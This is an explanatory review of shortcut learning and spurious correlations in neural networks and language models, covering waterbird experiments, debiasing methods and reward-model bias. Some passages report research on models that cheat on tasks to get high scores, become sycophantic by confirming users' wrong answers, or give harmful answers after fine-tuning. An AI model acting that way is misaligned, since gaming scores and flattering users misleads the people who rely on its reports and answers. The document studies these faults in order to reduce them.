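Suppose a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds computes one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. It adds them with weights of 1 and 3, and a positive score means waterbird. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Replacing the background with plain grey brings the second number to about 0 and the score to about 1, so the network classifies the bird correctly. The network represented the bird correctly in both images, but the land background outweighed it in the first.

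Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks behave much like this. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary photographs on versions of the waterbird data in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, and measured worst-group accuracy on two kinds of test picture:

| Training pictures | Test pictures with backgrounds | Test pictures on plain grey |
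|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation becomes perfect, the first column falls by more than half, but the last hardly changes. In the bottom row, a network that had never seen a misleading background still lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, so some of the errors in the other rows may come from clutter rather than the shortcut.

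Most cues can't be removed the way a background can, so Kirichenko and colleagues also used a more general test, last-layer retraining. They discarded the last layer, froze everything before it, and fit a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. Because the frozen layers can't learn anything new, if accuracy on minority examples rises sharply, those layers must already have contained information about the intended feature.

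Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this test to six datasets, including MultiNLI and a collection of toxic comments. On the standard waterbird data, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 90.6% without this retraining and 90.0% with it.

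After retraining the last layer, Izmailov and colleagues found that none of the special methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset. These methods had mostly changed how the last layer weighted the features, which were about as good after ordinary training.

The choice of pretraining greatly affected the features, but strong regularisation (penalties that keep the weights small) had little effect. For the waterbirds, pretraining may have supplied the bird features before fine-tuning began, in which case the result shows only that fine-tuning didn't destroy them. The satellite images and chest X-rays among the six datasets are better evidence that networks also learn such features during fine-tuning, because these images look so different from the pretraining images.

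### Why this does not contradict gradient starvation

Gradient starvation predicts that when a cue already explains the labels, too little error remains for the network to learn anything else. But these networks still represented the intended feature well. Most of the apparent conflict goes away if the correlation was imperfect, because the examples where the cue fails leave some error for the network to learn from.

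Suppose again that the cue gives majority examples a margin of 5 and minority examples a margin of −5. If 1% of the examples are minority examples, they supply about 60% of the remaining force on the weights:

0.01 × 0.993 / (0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.60

Without minority examples, the only remaining training signal is the weak one from examples the network already classifies confidently. Increasing the correlation from 99% to 100% therefore matters far more than increasing it from 95% to 99%.

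Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on networks without pretraining, using stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the cue. The bottom half always determined the label and showed either a digit (7 or 9), clothing (a coat or a dress) or a vehicle (a car or a truck). The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

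At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero for all three kinds of picture. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100%, it could still classify the digits and clothing well. The only clear exception was the cars and trucks at 100%, which were the hardest pictures to tell apart. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignored the photographs in this same combination.

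A perfect correlation therefore does not always keep the intended feature out of the internal layers. The feature also has to be much harder to learn than the cue. This is consistent with the definition of gradient starvation, which concerns how strongly the network's output responds to a feature. The output can barely respond to a feature even when earlier layers still encode it.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) returned to the exception, repeating the test with perfectly correlated digits and vehicle photographs. Accuracy fell to about 48% when the digits were random but stayed at 99.9% when the photographs were random. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) asked whether a network can learn the photographs if it cannot use the digits in its usual way.

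Yunis trained a small network to convergence, then found the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix, meaning the combinations of inputs to which that layer responded most. In the next round, a new network started from scratch, and the training program removed the part of every update that lay along those directions:

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are the directions collected so far, and I is the identity matrix. After each round, Yunis added three more directions per matrix to V.

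In the first rounds, swapping the two digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. After many rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures. The networks also made more mistakes on ordinary test pictures, because the vehicles are harder to recognise. So the networks could use the information in the photographs, but ordinary training did not lead them to do so.

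This is weaker than finding good vehicle features hidden inside the ordinary network. A linear probe that Yunis trained on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3% in networks from late rounds (chance is 50%). Yunis thinks both figures are probably too high, because the probe was large enough to learn some of the distinction itself. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on the photographs without the digits scored 95.4%. Gradient starvation seems to have left only a trace of the intended feature when a perfect and much simpler cue was available.

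### Cues that remain after a network learns the task

*Complexity Matters* found that small networks can also keep representing the spurious cue after they have learned the intended feature. In one task, each input was a list of numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label was the product of ten of these numbers, and the cue was the product of four others, which matched the label in 90% of the training examples.

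The network's hidden units separated into two subnetworks. One had large weights on the cue's four inputs and kept them throughout training. The other had no particular focus at first, but gradually developed large weights on the ten inputs that determined the label. The last layer's weights on the cue's units also stayed fairly stable, especially when the correlation was strong.

If the cue and the intended feature sit in separate units, retraining the last layer can reduce the weights on the cue's units without affecting the others. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that most of the improvement from retraining came from smaller weights on the cue's units, and saw the same pattern in the waterbird data and in stacked pictures.

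LaBonte and Muthukumar also saw separate subnetworks in simulations of the XOR task where the minority share λ was fixed and fairly large. The network's weight on the cue grew quickly, overshot and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn the XOR rule. These neurons had little weight on the cue, and the neurons that relied on the cue had little weight on the rule. A larger minority share produced a larger subnetwork for the rule, but the weight on the cue never disappeared.

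### How long the intended feature takes to catch up

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate this time for a single idealised neuron. The neuron first learns only the cue, which gives majority examples a margin of γ and minority examples a margin of −γ. The majority pushes γ up and the minority pushes it down, and the two forces are equal when

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) = λ / (1 + e^−γ)

The solution is

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

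At this point the cue has stopped growing, but the intended feature has not. It is right on majority and minority examples alike, so both push it up. Each group contributes a force of λ(1 − λ). The calculation assumes that the neuron's output weight is as large as its weight on the cue, so both are √γ* at this point. The square of the output weight, γ*, multiplies the total force, which gives the intended feature a growth rate of

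R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

If its weight starts at w₀ and grows exponentially at this rate, it equals the weight on the cue, √γ*, after a time

t = ln(√γ*/w₀) / R

Time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With w₀ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Minority share λ | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 | about 370 |
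| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 | about 11,400 |

Reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes the intended feature take between four and five times as long to overtake the cue, and reducing it further to 0.1% multiplies that time by nearly seven. If training stopped after 1,000 steps, the intended feature would have overtaken the cue only in the first row.

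The calculation ignores how the growing intended feature affects the margins, but this matters only shortly before the crossing. A larger limitation is that it describes one neuron, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the analysis of a full network open. In *Complexity Matters*, the time networks needed to learn the intended feature hardly changed with the strength of the correlation up to a threshold, then rose steeply. But even with 1% minority examples, the networks eventually learned the feature perfectly.

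### Why more training removes the cue so slowly

One might expect training to delete the cue once the network no longer needs it. The usual loss gives little incentive to do so. Suppose the intended feature contributes m to every example's margin, while the cue adds k for majority examples and subtracts k for minority ones. Once the network is confident, the force from an example is roughly e^−margin, so the cue stops changing when

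(1 − λ)e^−(m + k) = λe^−(m − k)

The m cancels, which leaves

k = ½ ln((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.1 this is about 1.1, however well the network has learned the task. If the cue's contribution were only 1, gradient descent would still increase it slightly, even if the network already classified every training example correctly, because a little extra margin on the majority lowers the average loss more than the lost margin on the minority raises it.

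The cue loses relative importance as m grows, but m grows only with the logarithm of training time. In this model, m is about 6.4 at time 1,000, when the cue contributes 17% as much as the intended feature, and about 13.3 at time 1,000,000, when it contributes 8% as much. Training a thousand times longer therefore roughly halves the cue's relative influence.

The remaining cue doesn't change the answer on clear examples, but it can when the intended feature is faint. If the bird in a blurred photograph contributes a margin of only 0.5, a contribution of −1.1 from the background reverses the answer. A developer who tests only on clear minority examples would wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

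These equations assume that both features are equally clear in every training example and that the network can adjust them independently. Real networks may retain more of the cue than the equations predict, because whole groups of neurons specialise in it. *Complexity Matters* suggests that these neurons are much harder to unlearn through gradient descent when the correlation is strong.

### Memorising the exceptions

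A network with many more weights than training examples can also fit the minority examples by memorising them while it keeps using the cue for the others. It memorises them from details that happen to identify them, such as an odd word in a review or a speck in a photograph. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this argument, which goes back to Sagawa and colleagues (2020).

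When a straight boundary can separate the training data, a linear classifier with many features has many such boundaries available. Gradient descent tends towards the one that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. This favours features with large values, because they need only small weights.

In the artificial data, the intended feature is about ±1 and the cue about ±5. Using the intended feature alone takes a weight of about 1, which makes the sum of squared weights about 1. Using the cue takes a weight of only 0.2, which adds just 0.04 to that sum, but leaves every exception with a margin of −1. To correct an exception, the classifier has to use that example's random noise to raise its margin by 2. The squares of an example's noise values add up to about 400, so if different examples' noise doesn't overlap, each correction adds 2²/400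 = 0.01 to the sum of squared weights.

With 50 exceptions, the cue and the memorised corrections add up to 0.04 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.54, about half the total for the intended rule. With 100 exceptions, the two totals are about equal. The solution with the lowest total combines both approaches, but it relies more on the cue when there are fewer exceptions. The memorised noise doesn't help on new data, so the classifier gets the new exceptions wrong.

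Holstege and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 training examples, about 10% of them exceptions. Ordinary logistic regression did badly on the exceptions once the data contained enough noise features. When they transformed the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples, so the size of the cue had caused much of the problem.

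Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut makes the shortcut more durable. The network learns from an exception only while it gets that exception wrong or is unsure of it. Once it has memorised the exceptions, most of the pressure to learn the intended feature is gone. If the network learns the intended feature first, it doesn't need to memorise the exceptions.

Fine-tuned language models have more than enough weights to memorise the exceptions. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, BERT's loss on the minority examples in MultiNLI eventually approached zero, but its accuracy on HANS reached only 62.5%. This is consistent with BERT memorising some of the exceptions and learning a general rule from others, although the unfamiliar grammar in HANS also explains some of the errors. Testing on held-out minority examples from MultiNLI would separate the effect of memorisation from that of unfamiliar grammar,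 because a model can't have memorised examples it never saw.

### How the goblins outlasted the Nerdy personality

A chat assistant's habits can survive simply because later training changes a habit only if the new examples or rewards bear on it. For instance, Tülu 3's habit of inventing program output for problems in LaTeX survived later reinforcement learning on maths. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models even passed from one released model to the next.

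OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI has not described taking any action at the time.

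The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators traced most of the goblins to the small share of responses that used the Nerdy personality. To find the cause, they compared reinforcement learning answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

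That explained the habit within the personality. OpenAI attributes its persistence elsewhere to the reuse of earlier models' answers as training data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Reusing a model's answers as fine-tuning data can carry a habit into the next model, but something else has to reinforce the habit for it to become more common. Suppose half of each new model's fine-tuning answers come from the previous model and the other half never mention goblins. After SFT, a model uses a phrase about as often as it appears in the data, as Murray and colleagues found with "I hope it is correct". The habit would therefore halve with every generation. If a reward doubled it before each reuse, it would hold steady, and a stronger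 reward would make it grow.

Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Most mentions had come from conversations that used the Nerdy prompt, and those conversations had stopped, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had unlearned the habit.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the habit returned in a model that never offered the personality. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures, which suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

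OpenAI has strong evidence that the reward favoured the creatures. Its account of how they reached GPT-5.5 is plausible but less certain, because it has published no experiment that trains the same model with and without the reused answers.

### Training a model on its own answers

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports a controlled test of what happens to a shortcut when a model learns from its own output. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings, usually without human labels. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one to which it gave the highest average probability.

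The researchers, Africa and Mani, first fine-tuned models with between 7 and 70 billion weights to have a known fault. One fault was the shortcut from the filtered restaurant reviews, where "ambiance" predicts a positive opinion. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again:

| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on risky financial advice | 160 | 72% |
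| Cheating on tasks to get a high score | 175 | 63% |
| The "ambiance" shortcut | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Further training did not reliably reduce reliance on the "ambiance" shortcut. Reliance rose in some runs and fell in others, sometimes by a lot, but the average change across the five methods in which the model generates its own labels was only 0.3 percentage points in models of up to 20 billion weights. The other two methods train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading addition to the prompt. One lowered reliance on the cue by an average of 13.2 points and the other raised it by 9.5, but with only 20 runs each and such varied results, neither effect was statistically significant.

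We would expect this result if the model uses the same shortcut to label the new data. For example, if it labels 90% of negative reviews that mention ambiance as positive, then 90% of its labels for those reviews will support the shortcut. A model that learns to reproduce these labels should rely on the shortcut about as much as it did before. Choosing the most confident answer doesn't help unless the model is more confident when it ignores the cue.

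The sycophancy in this experiment was also a shortcut. Africa and Mani had fine-tuned the models on about 20 maths problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was right every time, so the data contained no minority examples, and the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training made the sycophancy worse in three of four runs.

Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, and the researchers suggest that selecting for consistency favours such stable behaviour over more erratic faults. Selection seems to be part of the cause, because sycophancy barely changed when they trained models on the single most likely answer to each prompt, without selection.

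The effect of consistency training also depended on the model's earlier training. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but had almost no net effect in the versions that Llama's developers had already fine-tuned as assistants.

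## Finding and breaking spurious correlations

Methods for removing shortcuts depend on assumptions about how models learn them. Some methods assume that a model learns the spurious cue before the intended feature, some that the cue leaves only a weak trace in the weights, and others that someone already knows the cue. How well each method works is therefore evidence about whether its assumption is correct.

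### Searching text for cues

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues in text. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs this code on the data and keeps the patterns that go with a label more often than chance would allow. Each pattern must pass the test on two separate parts of the data.
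3. It checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label too often on minority examples, where the pattern is present but the label is different.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier depends on the pattern.

The last two steps matter because a classifier may not rely on a strong correlation. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. Of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six.

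UNMASK can find only cues that fit in a line of code, so it misses tone and topic. It can also miss rare cues. Ravuru and Srivastava searched samples of 5,000 examples, and a sample that size from Tülu 3's data would contain only about one of the 220 prompts that taught the model who made it. In a set of toxic comments, UNMASK found six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, but not "male" or "female". Its edits can also change other properties of the text, and the program often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

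The patterns can also replace human labels when developers repair a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups for last-layer retraining, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. Last-layer retraining did not help on MultiNLI. Training the main model together with a small model that saw only the cues worked better, raising accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%. Last-layer retraining may have failed on MultiNLI because BERT doesn't represent word overlap separately from other features, whereas it may represent identity terms separately.

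### Auditing a medical dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines the dataset before anyone trains the final model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, score each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the width of the image, in two ways. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

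utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the tool adjusts the result for chance. If the attribute and the label each had two equally common values, a utility of 0.05 would mean they agree in about 63% of cases. Detectability measures how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

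The tool gave these scores for some attributes in a set of 25,331 skin images labelled benign or malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height probably reveal the camera or the clinic. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers marked the images with an artificial feature about as useful for predicting the label, trained a classifier, and then reversed the mark's link with the label. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal was complete.

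G-AUDIT can't score an attribute that nobody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset in which rulers often appear in pictures from a cancer clinic but not in those from a general clinic. Without a column for rulers, the tool could only flag a recorded attribute that correlates with them, such as image size. A low utility score doesn't show that a model will be fair. Skin colour scores zero because it doesn't predict the label, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if the data contain few examples of it. A doctor still has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

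### Giving minority examples more weight

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs a group label for every training example. It minimises the largest group loss L_g over the model's weights θ:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

In practice, training keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step, it multiplies q_g by e^(s × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and s sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose a cue gives majority examples a margin of 5 and minority examples a margin of −5, so that their losses are about 0.007 and 5.007. With s = 0.1, ten steps at these losses multiply the ratio of minority-group to majority-group weight by about 148.

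Group DRO requires no assumption about which feature the model learns first, but it can only protect groups that someone has defined and that appear in the data. It also has little effect once a large network has memorised the minority examples, because every group's training loss is then close to zero.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces group labels with an assumption about learning order:

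1. Train an ordinary model for a few passes through the data.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from the original starting point, counting each listed example several times.

If the first model has learned only the cue, it misclassifies exactly the minority examples. For the 1,000 restaurant reviews with a minority share of 10%, its mistakes would be the 100 exceptions. Counting each exception nine times gives them the same total weight as the 900 majority examples, so the cue no longer predicts the label. Counting each one 20 times would make the cue predict the opposite label.

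Just Train Twice depends on when the first model stops training. If it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions, and the list of misclassified examples is nearly empty. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their test on toxic comments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of examples, too few for it to work. The list also includes mislabelled examples, which then get extra weight. Developers can't easily tell which settings help the minority without group labels for at least some held-out examples.

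### Memorisation-guided debiasing

A successor, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), uses the learning order to choose a small training set. Fazla and Hashemi point out that a single difficulty score for each example mostly reflects the cue. For example, a common waterbird can look "hard" just because it stands on land. They therefore train two models and score each example twice.

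The first model is meant to learn only the cue. After every pass, each example gets the weight

e^(−loss / median loss)

An example with zero loss gets a weight of 1, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05, so training reinforces whatever the model learned first. The researchers then freeze this model and add its log probabilities to a second model's scores while the second model trains.

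A calculation shows why this pushes the second model towards the intended feature. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on majority examples and 0.1 on minority examples. Before the second model learns anything, the margins are +2.2 and −2.2, so a minority example affects the weight updates nine times as strongly as a majority example. If 10% of the examples are in the minority, the two groups have equal total effects, and the second model initially gains nothing by learning the cue.

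An example's difficulty for a model is the sum of its losses over that model's training. Researchers have used this sum to estimate how much memorisation an example requires, because it takes little compute. Fazla and Hashemi use two such scores to select examples, then train an ordinary model on them. With 10% of the waterbird data, worst-group accuracy was 11.33 points higher than with standard training.

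They prove that the cue dominates early training if

cue strength × (1 − 2λ) > strength of the intended feature

With a minority share λ of 5%, the cue must be about 11% stronger than the intended feature, and with 25% it must be twice as strong. The method needs no group labels, but it needs this condition to hold. In a dataset like the digits with a dim pixel, where the task was the dominant pattern, the first model would learn the task and the scores would mix up the two features.

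### Cutting the tail of the weight change

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, make almost the opposite assumption. They subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and split the difference for each matrix into separate components:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each component links one input direction of the matrix, vᵢ, to one output direction, uᵢ, and σᵢ is the component's size. The method keeps the largest components, deletes the rest and adds the result back to the original weights. This requires no further training.

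They tested three models on four datasets, including MultiNLI and toxic comments. In all 12 combinations, the edit reduced the gap between majority and minority accuracy by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components. Keeping the smallest components instead damaged accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, so the order of the components matters.

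Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the task in the large components of the weight update and stores less consistent patterns, such as demographic skew and annotator habits, in the small ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns the cue first. Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns strong patterns first, and those would be in the large components. A simpler explanation is that deleting most of the update moves the model partway back to its pretrained state, before it learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their results may combine both effects, and they did not examine the components directly.

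In one test, a marker was added to every negative film review and to no positive one, and fine-tuning taught the model only this shortcut. Accuracy on balanced data was about 51% after fine-tuning. Deleting more of the update raised accuracy towards the original model's 87%, so the best edit in this case was to undo the fine-tuning altogether.

Choosing how much to delete requires group labels, although making the edit does not. Sun and Troitskii picked the best setting for each combination using test data with known groups, so a developer without such data should expect smaller gains.

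### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving out that request when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0 to 2. The training prompt included the statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. They tested the model without this instruction on reviews where the correlation was reversed. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

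In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, a training prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers that training on insecure code otherwise causes.

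Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. This fits Ren's formula. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer is small, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

If this is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should work better. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two for the restaurant reviews and 0.57 to 0.69 in three other tests. But small changes in wording can affect the results. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* found that prompts meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed to, possibly because the models refused.

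An important objection to inoculation prompting is that any fixed training prompt can become a cue. The model may learn to associate both wanted and unwanted traits with that prompt. Removing the prompt would then weaken both, and part of the method's apparent success would come only from the difference between training and test prompts. In some follow-up experiments, a fixed but irrelevant prompt also suppressed traits. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt restored the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too.

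The objection can't explain the whole effect, because the unrelated instructions Wichers and colleagues tested worked much less well than relevant ones. The share it explains seems to vary between experiments.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address the problem by adding what are in effect minority examples. They take the 5% of training examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, repeat them until they make up a quarter of training, and give them varied ordinary prompts. Only the other examples get the inoculation prompt. On average across six tests, the models showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and more of the wanted one, than with standard inoculation. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the change of prompt mattered as well as the repetition.

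This method requires a reliable way to find clean examples. When the researchers let examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set, the trait appeared much more often. The models also still showed the trait when prompted to. Like all inoculation, the method works only if developers know what they want to prevent. Naming the intended feature in the prompt doesn't require that knowledge.

### When correcting one cue strengthens another

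In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue from a reward can increase a model's use of another. Preference training optimizes for every feature in the reward at once, and these features are correlated in the answers the model writes, so changing the reward for one changes how much training shifts the others.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and 0.5 for each unit of confidence. Both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. As with sycophancy, weak optimisation of strength k changes the average of each feature by k times its covariance with the reward:

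| | Reward for both | Reward for confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Change in length | +0.75k | −0.25k |
| Change in confidence | 0 | +0.5k |

At first, the reward for length makes answers less confident. When the developers remove that reward, answers get shorter, as intended, but also more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

A fixed benchmark of answers can't show this, because the result depends on the model being trained. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in that model's answers, confidence would rise by 0.5k with or without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models with identical scores on the benchmark, even if it includes the true quality of each answer. After training with the same corrected reward, the correction succeeds cleanly for the first model, succeeds but shifts another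 cue for the second, shifts a cue without improving quality for the third, and overcorrects for the fourth. Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring both quality and the other cues in the trained models' answers.

They also demonstrated the problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for length:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
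| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty had side effects, since training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. It is weaker evidence that the shift to confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so penalizing length doesn't make the model rely more on every other cue. The experiment also used one small model and a fixed penalty, which is cruder than many published corrections.

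Lamparth and colleagues retested one of those corrections on five reward models. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the corrected models tended to give shorter ones higher rewards, and in three of those four, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation.

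None of the 30 published methods surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another cue, though most of them may still work. Twelve reported better results from the trained model but did not measure the other relevant cues. Even the recommended test can rule out a shift only among the cues it measures, and because it compares averages, it can miss changes that leave the average the same.

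### Treating several cues at once

One approach is to correct many cues together. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change a reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. They then calculated weights that should lower the loss on the hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and raise it on the easy part, where style favours the right answer. They retrained the model with these weights.

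| Benchmark part | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the easy and hard parts shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched, so the model did not get better at judging content. A more detailed target, which separated subjects such as code and chat, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a second benchmark by 4.3 points. The method needs a benchmark that reverses the cues. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of benchmark, so the scores can't show what a language model trained on the new reward would do.

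The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require developers to name the spurious cues. The researchers split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the reward from the first part only. They train a second predictor to predict the raters' preference from the other part, and train the representation to make this predictor fail. They report that the reward model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy, and that language models trained with its reward did better on maths and dialogue.

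Training language models with the reward is a stronger test than a benchmark score. But the method has no independent way to decide which features are spurious. If raters prefer long answers, length helps predict their choices, so training favors keeping length in the part that determines the reward. Limiting how much information that part can hold may remove some of the information about length, but it could just as easily remove a weak sign of quality. Tie training gets information about which features are spurious from raters, who judge which answers are equally good.
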